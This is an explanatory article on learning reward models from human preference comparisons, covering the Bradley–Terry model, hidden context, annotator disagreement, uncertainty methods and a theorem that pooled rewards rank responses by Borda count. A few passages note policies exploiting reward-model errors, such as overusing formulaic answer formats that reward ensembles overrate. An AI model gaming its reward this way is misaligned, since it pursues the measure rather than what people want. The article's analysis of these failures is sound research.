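# Modelling heterogeneous and underspecified human preferences in reward learning: distributional and clustering approaches

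## Learning a reward model from many people's comparisons

Reward learning is the part of machine learning that tries to infer what people want from the choices they make. Its best-known use is training chatbots. People read two answers to the same question and pick the better one, and a program uses many thousands of these picks to fit a reward model, a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

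People often want different things, but giving each response a single number assumes that they all want the same thing. Preferences are heterogeneous when people have different reward functions, and underspecified when the prompt, instructions and data don't settle which of several reward functions is intended. The methods that try to represent this range of reward functions all start from the standard procedure and change part of it.

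### Collecting the comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues introduced the modern form of the procedure in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They wanted to train simulated robots and game-playing programs towards goals that were hard to write down as a formula. Contractors watched two clips, each one to two seconds long, and marked one as better, both as equally good, or the pair as impossible to compare. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. Each robotics task used 700 answers, and about an hour of feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. The researchers asked for comparisons instead of scores because comparisons were easier for people to give in some domains and just as useful for learning.

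Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the method to a general-purpose language model, InstructGPT, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and the training set covered about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so one person ranking nine responses supplies 36 comparisons.

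Preference data is still collected in much the same way. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes scales of five or eight steps, from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which developers commonly reduce to a plain A or B before training. Professional workforces produce most of the data for the popular models, though some applications also show ordinary users two answers side by side. RLHF has become one of several training stages, alongside imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions. Labels from AI models have also replaced some human labels, but Lambert reports that the leading laboratories still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

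### The Bradley–Terry model

To get from picks to scores one needs an assumption about how the picks come about. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formalised in 1952, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) recount in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*. Every item has a positive strength, and its chance of winning a contest is its share of the two strengths added together. If r(a) is the logarithm of the strength of a, the rule becomes

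P(a over b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)) = σ(r(a) − r(b)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at t = 0. In RLHF the items are responses to one prompt and r is the reward.

Suppose a has a reward of 3 and b a reward of 1. The difference is 2, e^−2 is about 0.135, and 1/1.135 is 0.88, so a person picks a over b 88 times in 100. A difference of 1 would give 0.73, and a difference of 4 would give 0.98. Elo ratings in chess use the same principle to estimate the chance that one player beats another from the gap between their ratings.

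Raising the rewards to 103 and 101 leaves the difference at 2 and the probability at 0.88. Adding any constant c to both rewards has no effect, because (r(a) + c) − (r(b) + c) = r(a) − r(b), so no number of comparisons can determine where zero lies. The constant may differ from prompt to prompt, since people only compare responses to the same prompt. Developers set the zero by convention. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, shifted their rewards so that the answers their contractors had written had an average reward of 0.

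Multiplying all the rewards by a constant does change the model's predictions. Doubling them turns a difference of 2 into a difference of 4 and a predicted 88% into 98%, which the data could contradict. Fang and colleagues give an equivalent description of the model that explains what sets the unit of reward. Each response has a fixed utility, to which the person adds a new random draw from a standard Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve with a standard deviation of about 1.28), and the person picks the response with the larger total. A reward difference therefore measures how much more a person values one response than another, in units of the noise in that person's choices. Someone with a strong preference who answers hastily can produce the same 88% as someone with a weak preference who answers carefully.

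This becomes a problem with more than one person. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) point out that rewards learned from binary choices may have very different scales for different users, which disrupts later training of a chatbot or robot on all the users' rewards together.

### Fitting the rewards and training on them

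Developers fit the reward model by maximum likelihood: they look for the reward function under which the recorded picks would have been most probable. Each comparison contributes a loss of

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

and training adjusts the model's parameters to bring down the average. If the model puts a ahead by 2 and the person did pick a, the loss is 0.13. If the person picked b, it is 2.13.

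Suppose many people compare items a and b, and a share p of them pick a. Let Δ be a's reward minus b's. The average loss is −p log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) log(1 − σ(Δ)), and its slope with respect to Δ is σ(Δ) − p. The minimum is therefore where σ(Δ) = p, which gives Δ = log(p/(1 − p)), the log odds of picking a. An 88% majority gives a difference of about 2. If the vote is unanimous, no finite Δ minimises the loss, because the loss keeps falling as the difference grows. With many items, a finite solution exists only if, however the items are divided into two groups, each group contains an item that was preferred at least once to an item in the other. Adding a penalty on large rewards guarantees a finite solution.

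The reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number. It uses the same parameters for all responses instead of estimating a separate reward for each, so it can also score responses that no one has compared. InstructGPT's reward model had six billion parameters.

The chatbot itself is, in the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, a policy: a rule π that gives each possible response y a probability, given the prompt x. Training raises the average reward of its responses, but with a brake. The quantity to maximise is the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between π and the policy π_ref from which training started, a measure of how far the two have drifted apart. The brake is there because the reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy that pursues it without limit ends up exploiting its errors. Raheja and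 Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

with Z(x) chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1.

Under this formula, a small β can turn a majority preference among people into near-unanimity in the policy's output. Suppose the starting policy produces two responses equally often, and their rewards differ by 2. At β = 1, the trained policy favours the better one by e² to 1, or 88% of the time, which is how often people preferred it. At β = 0.5, the odds rise to e⁴ to 1, or about 55 to 1. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative, uses the same formula to fit the policy directly to the comparisons without a separate reward model. It still relies on the Bradley–Terry assumption, so it shares any problems that come from assuming one reward function for everybody.

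### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects a person's choice but is not an input to the reward model. The plainest case is who is answering. They write the utility of a response as u(a, z), where z stands for the hidden context and varies from one comparison to the next according to some distribution. A person in context z picks a over b if u(a, z) is greater than u(b, z), and picks at random if the two are equal. Leaving ties aside, the frequency with which a beats b in the pooled data is simply

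p(a, b) = the probability, over z, that u(a, z) > u(b, z).

Here z fully determines the choice, including any momentary carelessness, so the model needs no logistic curve. Poddar and colleagues instead keep the noise separate and apply the Bradley–Terry model within each context, so that the probability of choosing a over b is σ(r(a, z) − r(b, z)). Both conventions are workable, but they give the spread of utility different meanings. Under the first, it includes one person's inconsistency as well as differences between people.

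To show what goes wrong when z is ignored, Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that builds an assistant for high-school students applying to college. The company asks its customers which responses they find more helpful, and some comparisons involve information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather read something else.

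Suppose 80% of them are high-income, and assign invented utilities to the two answers. Leaving the grant out has utility 0 for everybody. Mentioning it has utility −1 for a high-income student, who wastes time reading about it, and 10 for a low-income student, who may not otherwise learn how to pay for college. The average utility of mentioning it is 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 10 = 1.2, so mentioning it is better on average. But 80% of the picks favour leaving it out, and the fitted reward difference is log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, in that direction. If the chatbot initially mentioned the grant half the time, its final odds of leaving it out are 16 to 1 at β = 0.5 and about a million to 1 at β = 0.1. The recorded picks would be the same if mentioning the grant had utility 1,000 for low-income students instead of 10.

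The comparisons omit two pieces of information. The first is how much each student cares, since a pick records which response was better but not by how much. The second is which student is asking. If the company had recorded income and given it to the reward model as an input, the model could have scored the grant information high for one group and low for the other, and nobody would need to weigh the 10 against the 1. But usually no one has recorded the relevant z or knows what it is.

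An evenly split population produces a different failure. Poddar and colleagues describe a case where some users want detailed answers and others want concise ones. If the two groups are equal in size, the model fits a reward difference of 0 between the two kinds of answer, the same as it would learn from people who had no preference. With more than two responses, the pooled ranking follows a voting rule called the Borda count.

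### Two responses to it

One approach is to predict a distribution of utilities for each response, rather than the single number an ordinary reward model predicts. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. The grant information should get a wide distribution, covering the mild annoyance of many and the strong interest of a few, while a reminder about an application deadline should get a narrow one. The width would remain even with unlimited comparisons, because it reflects hidden context. A designer can therefore take a wide distribution as a sign that something unrecorded affects how people judge the response, and a cautious designer can steer the chatbot away from responses whose distributions extend to low utilities. However, the distribution describes the response and doesn't show where any particular student falls within it.

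The alternative is to infer something about each user and make the reward depend on it. A mixture model infers which of K unobserved types the user belongs to, each with its own reward function. The variational preference learning of Poddar and colleagues instead uses a latent vector, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a few of the user's earlier choices. The reward model takes this vector as an extra input. A student who has tended to pick answers about fees and scholarships might get a vector that leads the model to score the grant information highly. Poddar and colleagues say that the distributional method captures uncertainty but cannot accurately predict the reward for a particular user. Although they are promoting a rival method, they are plainly right about this, because the distributional model receives no information about the user. The later paper *Swap-guided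 Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also encodes a user's preference from a small number of comparisons, and conditions the policy itself on the result.

### Anonymous and user-linked data

The two approaches need different data. Distributional methods can work from anonymous data, where each record holds a prompt, the chosen response and the rejected one. Variational preference learning needs user-linked data, which adds a code showing which answers came from the same person. The code need not reveal a name, age or income. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025), which adapts the method for its own experiments, describes the method's input as several labelled pairs from each user's earlier interactions.

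Poddar and colleagues call this the only additional requirement over standard RLHF, and an easy one to meet when annotators label in batches. That seems fair for contract labelling, since forty people ranking responses to 33,000 prompts must have done hundreds of rankings each, on average. But the standard loss has no term for who made each comparison, so the link between contractors and their rankings is lost by the time the reward model trains on the data. The requirement is harder to meet with ordinary users, because a new user has no earlier answers to link.

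The code links each person's answers, which helps distinguish noisy choices from differences in preference. Imagine two populations choosing between *a* and *b*. In the first, everyone has the same reward function, with *a* ahead of *b* by 2, and choices are noisy, so each person picks *a* with probability 0.88. In the second, there is no noise, but 88% of people always pick *a* and the other 12% always pick *b*. Anonymous answers to this question can't distinguish the two populations, however many are collected. But if each person answers twice and the answers are linked, the two answers agree in 0.88² + 0.12², or 79%, of cases in the first population, assuming the noise is independent each time, and in all cases in the second. Real datasets seldom repeat a question, so in practice the evidence has to come from answers to different questions, such as whether people who picked the shorter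 answer to one prompt also tend to pick the shorter answer to the next.

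## Why preference labels disagree

When two people label the same pair of responses and choose differently, the dataset records their choices but not their reasons. They may want different things, they may want the same thing but have understood the request or the instructions differently, or one of them may have been careless. Even with a single annotator, the right reward function can remain uncertain because the comparisons are too few or too similar to identify it. A developer who mistakes one of these situations for another may average out a minority's preferences or personalise a chatbot to someone's labelling mistakes.

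### Four sources of spread

Heterogeneous preferences produce lasting disagreement. A low-income student who picks the answer about the Pell Grant today would pick it again next week, and a high-income student would keep picking the other. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind gives a more precise estimate of this disagreement but doesn't reduce it.

People with identical tastes can give different labels when the goal is underspecified, because each fills in the missing details differently. Collecting more labels under the same wording won't resolve this disagreement, but clearer wording may.

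Noise is the variation in a person's answers when they judge the same comparison more than once. It arises when they skim a response, click the wrong option, or choose arbitrarily between responses they find nearly equal. More labels give a better estimate of how often people pick each response because errors in both directions average out, even though each label is still as noisy as the last.

Collecting more data fixes only one of the four causes, a shortage of data, and only if the new comparisons cover the responses whose rewards are uncertain.

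Researchers often group these sources together. The hidden context of Siththaranjan and colleagues covers people's differences, their inconsistency, and the goal they were told to judge by. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) counts both inattention and unclear guidelines as noise, and reserves "signal" for disagreement that comes from personal beliefs and experience. The interview questions in *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026) make finer distinctions. An annotation is an error if it departs from the stated guidelines, ambiguous if underspecified instructions allow several correct answers, and subjective if the answer depends on personal values, feelings, tastes or opinions. These definitions are more useful because each points to a different remedy.

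Preference labels are considerably noisy even when people answer with some care. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response 68% of the time. If everyone had a favourite in each pair and the same probability of picking it each time, that probability would be 80%, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The sample is small, and the scale had a middle option, so some of the changes may have been moves to or from a tie. Repeated questions are rare, so *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) instead compares the scores that the same annotator gave to similar items in two existing datasets. It reports systematic inconsistencies in both, though some of the differences may be deliberate because the items are not identical.

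### Three senses of underspecification

A prompt, the annotators' instructions or the training data can be underspecified. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives "Pretend you are a postgresql server" as an example of an ambiguous prompt. One response describes itself, in the first person, as a robust and scalable server. The other prints a database command prompt and waits. Both do what the user asked, and only the user knows which one they wanted.

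Instructions can be just as underspecified. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) considers annotators given a list of principles, such as being helpful and avoiding harm. If every principle favours the same response, the annotator has nothing to decide. If two principles conflict, the annotator must choose which has priority, and if none favours either response, the annotator can choose on any grounds.

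Which quality annotators prioritise can reverse their labels. Raters were to prefer helpful responses in one part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset and harmless responses in another. In *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a reward model on each part. The model trained for helpfulness agreed with 73% of the helpfulness labels but only 33% of the harmlessness labels, well below the 50% expected by chance. The model trained for harmlessness showed nearly the reverse pattern. Annotators with the same tastes could produce equally contradictory labels if they interpreted one vague instruction in these two ways.

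Clearer instructions can settle disagreements of this kind, as *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) points out for judging whether one sentence follows from another. But in preference labelling, if annotators rank helpfulness and harmlessness differently because of their own values, an instruction that fixes the ranking makes their labels agree without resolving their disagreement.

Training data are underspecified when several reward functions fit them equally well. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained five language models from scratch, identical except for the random seed, and fine-tuned each of them five times on the same human comparisons. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. For summaries, models of the largest size averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models built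 on different language models scored the same 16 new responses, their top-scoring responses differed more than half the time. Training a policy against one of the reward models widened the disagreement, because the policy moved towards responses unlike any in the comparisons. More labels on ordinary responses would do little to settle how these unusual ones should be scored.

### What annotators disagree about

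Zhang and colleagues studied which of these sources accounts for most disagreement in real data. They obtained the individual labels for two datasets whose creators had previously released only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, each judged by four people. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five people scored each response from 1 to 5. They called a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, excluding pairs where everyone saw a tie or had only a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 were diverging.

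They then read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the apparent causes into ten categories. A pair could belong to several, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Class | Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Prompt with several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
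| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, one refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes or degenerate output in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotator error. They report that style or differing readings of an unclear prompt influenced over 75% of disagreements. This is good evidence against dismissing dissent as noise, but it doesn't measure how much noise there is. The "errors" in the table are mistakes in the responses, which some annotators missed or minded less than others did. An annotator's wrong click leaves no trace in the text, and a researcher looking for the cause of the resulting disagreement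 will usually find a difference in length to attribute it to. The researchers examined only contested pairs, so the table doesn't show whether length differences are less common where annotators agreed. The 75% figure also combines differences in taste with ambiguity in the prompt, which a clarifying question might resolve.

*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) supports part of the conclusion with a different method, a statistical model that separates item difficulty from each annotator's lasting tendencies. In its case study, much of the disagreement came from those tendencies and from consistent patterns of agreement between particular annotators, rather than from item difficulty alone.

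Ordinary reward models do not capture this disagreement. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models on the majority label for each MultiPref pair and tested them on new pairs. On average, the models gave the response they scored higher a 0.79 probability of winning when annotators had agreed and 0.80 when they had diverged. Training on every individual label lowered these averages to 0.67 and 0.66 but still did not separate the two kinds of pair. Models that also predict a variance for each response distinguished them better.

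### Uncertainty about the reward function

A developer can estimate how far the data leave the reward function open by training several reward models on the same comparisons and looking at how much they differ. This is an ensemble. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods of this kind, describes ensembles as the predominant approach. With K models, the predicted reward is the average r̄ of their scores r_1, …, r_K, and the uncertainty is their standard deviation,

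u = √( Σ (r_k − r̄)² / (K − 1) ).

Bayesian inference addresses the same uncertainty with probabilities. It starts from a prior p(h), which says how plausible each reward function h is before any data arrive, and multiplies it by the probability that h gives to the observed choices D:

p(h | D) ∝ p(D | h) · p(h).

The result, called the posterior, is a probability distribution over h given the data. Computing an exact posterior over all the parameters of a large network is infeasible, so the methods in *RewardUQ* approximate it with a Gaussian, usually over the last layer or another small set of parameters.

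Neither tool measures how much people differ. Suppose 10 people compare responses *a* and *b*, and 5 choose each. Starting from a uniform prior, the posterior puts the share of the population that prefers *a* between 23% and 77%, with 95% probability. If 1,000 people answer and 500 choose each, the range shrinks to between 47% and 53%. The estimate is much more precise, but people are still evenly split. An ensemble trained on the larger sample would have almost no spread, since every member would fit a reward difference close to 0.

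*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) computes both the spread of an ensemble's value estimates (usually called epistemic uncertainty) and the spread of several annotators' ratings of the same action (usually called aleatoric uncertainty). The aleatoric measure still does not separate lasting differences between people from noise.

Reward models in an ensemble can agree closely and still be wrong, because they may share a mistake. Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles made policies less prone to exploiting reward model errors, especially when the ensemble members were built on differently trained language models. But policies still learned to overuse formulaic answer formats that every member rated too highly.

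Lee and colleagues also use an ensemble, but to adapt a model to a particular person or group. Their method, hypothesis reweighting, trains 100 small output layers, or heads, on pooled comparisons, then uses a few labelled examples to weight them. Each head's weight is proportional to e^(−L), where L is the number of those examples it gets wrong. After five examples, a head with no mistakes has about 20 times (e³) the weight of a head with three. The training data doesn't need to be linked to users, but the few labelled examples must come from the person or group the model is adapting to.

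Reweighting works only if some combination of heads resembles the user, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge. All the heads fit the same pooled data, so a head that matched a minority's preferences on well-covered questions would fit badly. The heads can differ where the data don't settle which answer is preferred, and Lee and colleagues encourage this by adding a fixed, randomly initialised network to each one. The spread among heads therefore comes partly from a design choice, and nothing ensures that it matches the spread among people. On the harmlessness labels, reweighting raised accuracy from 51% to 58%, while fine-tuning on harmlessness data reached 73%. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, the smaller version's score rose from 88.4% to 89.7% with ten examples for each type of task, but fell with only one.

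### Explaining a 50–50 split

An even vote between two responses could have any of the explanations given so far, or either of two others that the voting form can create or hide. Each explanation suggests a different follow-up.

| Possible explanation | Follow-up | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| People want different things | Ask the same people again | Each person repeats their pick |
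| Answers are pure noise | Ask the same people again | About half of them switch |
| The prompt or instructions have two readings | State the intended reading and ask again | The split narrows |
| Nobody has a preference, but the form requires a pick | Add a "no preference" option | Most people choose it |
| People overlook an important difference | Point it out or allow more time | The vote moves towards one response |
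| Too few people have answered | Ask many more | The share may move away from 50% |

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, use a simple model to prove which of these follow-ups are necessary. Each annotator has a stable type. On a given question, the annotator's underlying answer is +1 for *a*, −1 for *b*, or 0 for anything else, such as a tie or a refusal to compare. The average answer of one type is m. Three numbers describe the question: μ, the average of m over the population; τ, the variance of m between types, which measures lasting disagreement; and α, the share of answers that are 0. If the form allows only *a* or *b*, an annotator whose answer is 0 tosses a fair coin.

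The share of anonymous votes for *a* is then (1 + μ)/2, whatever τ and α may be. Unlimited votes determine μ and tell us nothing more about the other two than that

α ≤ 1 − |μ| and τ ≤ 1 − α − μ².

When μ = 0, everyone may be answering at random (τ = 0, α = 0), the population may be split into two firmly opposed halves (τ = 1, α = 0), or nobody may have a preference (τ = 0, α = 1). No statistical test on anonymous votes can tell these three cases apart. Lopsided votes are ambiguous too. The 80% of picks against mentioning the Pell Grant could come from a population in which 60% of students want it left out, 40% have no preference and toss a coin, and nobody wants it included.

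Asking people the same question twice reveals τ. Two answers from one type are independent draws with average m, so their product averages m², and subtracting μ² from the population average of that product leaves the variance τ. Equivalently, and more simply, τ/2 is the rate at which two different people disagree minus the rate at which one person disagrees with themselves. For example, two different people in an evenly split population disagree half the time. If individuals contradict themselves 20% of the time, τ is 0.6, and most of the disagreement comes from lasting differences between people. A "no preference" option reveals α directly, and determining all three numbers takes both repeated answers and "no preference" answers. Recovering the whole distribution of user types is a harder problem with its own theorems.

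Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on simulated data, and their guarantees require a lot of data. By their formula, which gives a worst-case bound, classifying a single question with 95% confidence takes about 9,000 repeated pairs when τ and α lie at least 0.13 from the cut-off values. The independence assumption is also easily violated. If someone remembers their first answer and repeats it to be consistent, a random choice will look like a firm preference.

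Lasting disagreement still needs interpreting, because a person who misreads an instruction the same way both times adds to τ just as a person with unusual tastes does. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) treat consistent opposition as hostile or mistaken. They assume one reward function R for everyone and give annotator k a trust value α_k (unrelated to the α above), so that the probability of picking *a* is σ(α_k(R(a) − R(b))). A negative α_k reverses that annotator's labels. This is sensible for sabotage, but in comparisons about the Pell Grant it would count the low-income students' choices as further evidence for leaving the grant out. The data can't determine which sign is right, because reversing the sign of R and of every α_k leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Hosseini and colleagues settle the sign by assuming that most annotators are reliable,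 which in a dispute over tastes means siding with the majority.

### Differences that readers miss

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, studies the case where people would agree if they looked closely enough. One response might contain a subtle but serious mistake that few readers notice. Xing writes the log odds of picking *a* over *b* as

ℓ = η + βΔ,

where Δ is the reward difference a person would see after full consideration, β ≥ 0 is the attention that reaches the comparison, and η is a default, such as a habit of picking the first or better-formatted response. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case with η = 0 and β = 1.

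Choice probabilities determine only ℓ, not the individual values of its three terms. Suppose 73% of people pick *a*, so that ℓ is 1. If the default is 0, the reward difference could be 1 with full attention, or 10 with β = 0.1. The reward difference could also be 0, with a default of 1. It could even be −1, with full attention and a default of 2, in which case most people are picking the worse response. Xing proves that any reward function can fit the observed probabilities if the defaults are unrestricted. More labels or a larger network cannot solve this problem, and a Bayesian prior can only favour one explanation by assumption.

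Uneven attention can also produce a wrong ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. In Xing's example, A is better than B and B is better than C. About 60% of people pick A over B, 60% pick A over C, and 88% pick B over C, where the difference is easy to see. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of these comparisons ranks B first, because B's large margin over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

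Xing looked for such inconsistencies in about 15,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. The votes covered 32 language models. No single set of scores could reproduce the voting pattern (p = 0.008), though the misfit was small. Uneven attention would explain the misfit, but Xing grants that pooling different people and prompts could also produce it.

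How long people take to choose may supply some of the missing information. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 participants made 31,854 judgements about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer and almost none about the size of the difference. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. Participants took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Annotation platforms could easily record these times. But the experimenters varied only the size of the difference, not how well it was hidden. A reader who misses a mistake in a fluent answer may choose quickly, and the response time would then look like that of an easy comparison.

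## What a single reward model learns from pooled answers

Fitting one Bradley–Terry model to everyone's answers produces a single ranking of responses, however much people disagree. If there are only two responses, the majority's choice ranks first. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that with three or more, the fitted model ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by how it does against all the others. Under this rule, a response can come second even if it has the highest average utility and a majority prefers it to each rival.

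### The Borda count theorem

Let p(a, b) be the share of people who pick *a* over *b*. The Borda count of *a* is the average probability that it beats a response drawn at random from the N available:

BC(a) = (1/N) Σ_c p(a, c).

The sum includes *a*'s comparison with itself, which counts as 1/2. The usual election version of the rule gives a candidate one point for every rival a voter ranks lower and produces the same order.

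According to the theorem, r(a) > r(b) exactly when BC(a) > BC(b), provided that the data are unlimited, every pair of responses comes up equally often, and the reward function can give any response any score. People's choices need not follow the Bradley–Terry model.

The proof starts from the slope of the loss, which for a single pair is σ(Δ) − p. With many responses, a change in r(a) affects every comparison that involves *a*, and at the minimum the slopes of all these comparisons add up to zero. Adding 1/2 to both sides for the self-comparison gives

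Σ_c σ(r(a) − r(c)) = Σ_c p(a, c).

The right-hand side is N times the Borda count of *a*. The left-hand side is the number of wins the model predicts for *a* if *a* is compared with each response once. This number rises with r(a), and the formula is the same for every response, so a response with a higher Borda count must have a higher reward. A penalty on large rewards adds a positive multiple of r(a) to the left-hand side, which therefore still rises with r(a), so the order of the responses stays the same.

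Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that, when choices contain no extra noise, the Borda count of a response is its average percentile in people's individual rankings. Someone who badly needs a response and someone who mildly prefers it both rank it first, and their rankings count equally, so strong preferences have less influence than they would in an average of utilities. That hurts the low-income students who need to hear about the Pell Grant, but Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

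A simulation tested the theorem using numbers between 0 and 1 as responses. For everyone, the utility of a number below 0.8 is the number itself. A number of 0.8 or more has a utility of twice itself for half the people and zero for the other half, so its average utility is still the number itself. The Borda count rises to 0.9 as the response approaches 0.8, then drops by half at 0.8 because half the population ranks responses from that point on at the bottom. The fitted rewards closely followed the Borda count and departed from the average utility.

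### Second place with a majority over every rival

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the problem goes beyond outvoted minorities by constructing a case where the majority prefers the response with the higher average value in every pair. In a population of three groups, response *a* is worth 10 to 60% of people and 0 to the rest, *b* is worth 3 to 90% and 1 to the rest, and *c* is worth 2 to everybody.

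| | *a* | *b* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 60% of people | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Utility for 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Average utility | 6 | 2.8 | 2 |
| Borda count | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

Response *a* beats both *b* and *c* with 60% of the vote, and *b* beats *c* with 90%. The Borda count of *a* is (0.5 + 0.6 + 0.6)/3 = 0.57, and that of *b* is (0.4 + 0.5 + 0.9)/3 = 0.60. The fitted reward model therefore ranks *b* first, even though *a* beats *b* head to head and has more than twice *b*'s average utility.

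Solving the equations puts the reward for *b* about 0.15 above *a*'s, and the reward for *a* about 1.03 above *c*'s. With these rewards, the model predicts that 54% of people prefer *b* to *a*, when only 40% do. It also predicts 74% for *a* over *c* and 76% for *b* over *c*, when the true figures are 60% and 90%. Every pairwise prediction is off by 14 points, but the model still predicts the right number of wins for each response.

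Siththaranjan and colleagues note that voting theorists have long known that Borda count can reward voters for misreporting their preferences. In the example, the 60% who love *a* could falsely pick *c* whenever they see it against *b*, which would lower the Borda count of *b*. If slightly more than a sixth of them did this, *b*'s share against *c* would fall below 80% and *a* would rank first. They would need some idea of how everyone else was voting, which contractors who see one pair at a time rarely have, but an organised group of users rating a public chatbot might.

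Other voting rules can use the same vote shares. A developer could train a model to predict p(a, b) for each pair and then rank responses by the number of majority contests they win (the Copeland rule), which puts *a* first in the example. But many rules need people's complete rankings. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, among rules that give points for each position in a ranking, Borda count is the only one that a developer can compute from pairwise vote shares alone.

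### When averages can be recovered

The fitted ranking does match average utility under some conditions. Suppose each person's utility for a response is the population average plus a deviation, and that the deviations are independent between responses and have the same distribution for every response. Then, under a mild condition on that distribution, the response with the higher average also has the higher Borda count. This is because raising a response's average improves its chances against every other response, and no response has an unusual spread that could offset this.

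Momentary carelessness may produce independent and identically distributed deviations, but lasting differences in taste seldom will. Someone who likes one concise answer more than most people do will probably like another, so the deviations aren't independent. They also aren't identically distributed in the Pell Grant example, where people differ widely over answers that mention the grant but agree about answers that leave it out.

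In general, no method can recover the ranking of responses by average utility from anonymous comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this using two responses and two populations, with each population split into equal halves. Everyone in both populations assigns response *a* a utility of 0.

| | *b* for one half | *b* for the other half | Average for *b* | Share picking *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
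| First population | 3 | −1 | 1 | 50% |
| Second population | 1 | −3 | −1 | 50% |

On average, *b* is better than *a* in the first population and worse in the second, but both populations produce the same data. Any algorithm that gives the same output for the same data must be wrong about at least one of the populations.

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that pooled choices can fail to reveal a population's average ranking, even though people with stronger preferences choose more consistently under the Bradley–Terry model. If everyone's rewards are multiplied by 100, and enough completely indifferent people are added to make the original members 1% of the total, the average rewards are unchanged. But 99% of the votes are now random, so every vote share is close to one half. With larger multipliers and correspondingly more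 indifferent people, populations with opposite average rankings produce arbitrarily similar data. No fixed amount of data is therefore enough to infer the average ranking reliably better than by guessing. The argument works for any choice model in which probabilities change continuously with rewards.

The comparison format is the obstacle to learning the average utility. If people could report their utilities directly on a common scale, an ordinary least-squares fit would converge to that average. But a common scale requires a 7 from one person to mean the same as a 7 from another.

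### How developers choose the pairs

Real datasets don't contain every pair equally often, but the Borda result still holds in one such case. Shirali and colleagues show that if a developer draws both responses independently from the same distribution, the fitted reward model ranks responses by their chance of beating another response drawn from it. The result also covers direct preference optimisation (DPO). However, the ranking depends on the distribution the developer sampled from, even with unlimited data.

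In one example, half the people give three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half give them 3, 9 and 4. The averages are 4.5, 5 and 4, so the second response should rank first. A single reward model ranks it first if the third response makes up 2% of the sample and the other two share the rest equally. If the third response makes up 4%, the model ranks the first response highest. This small change matters because people are almost evenly split when they compare the first two responses directly.

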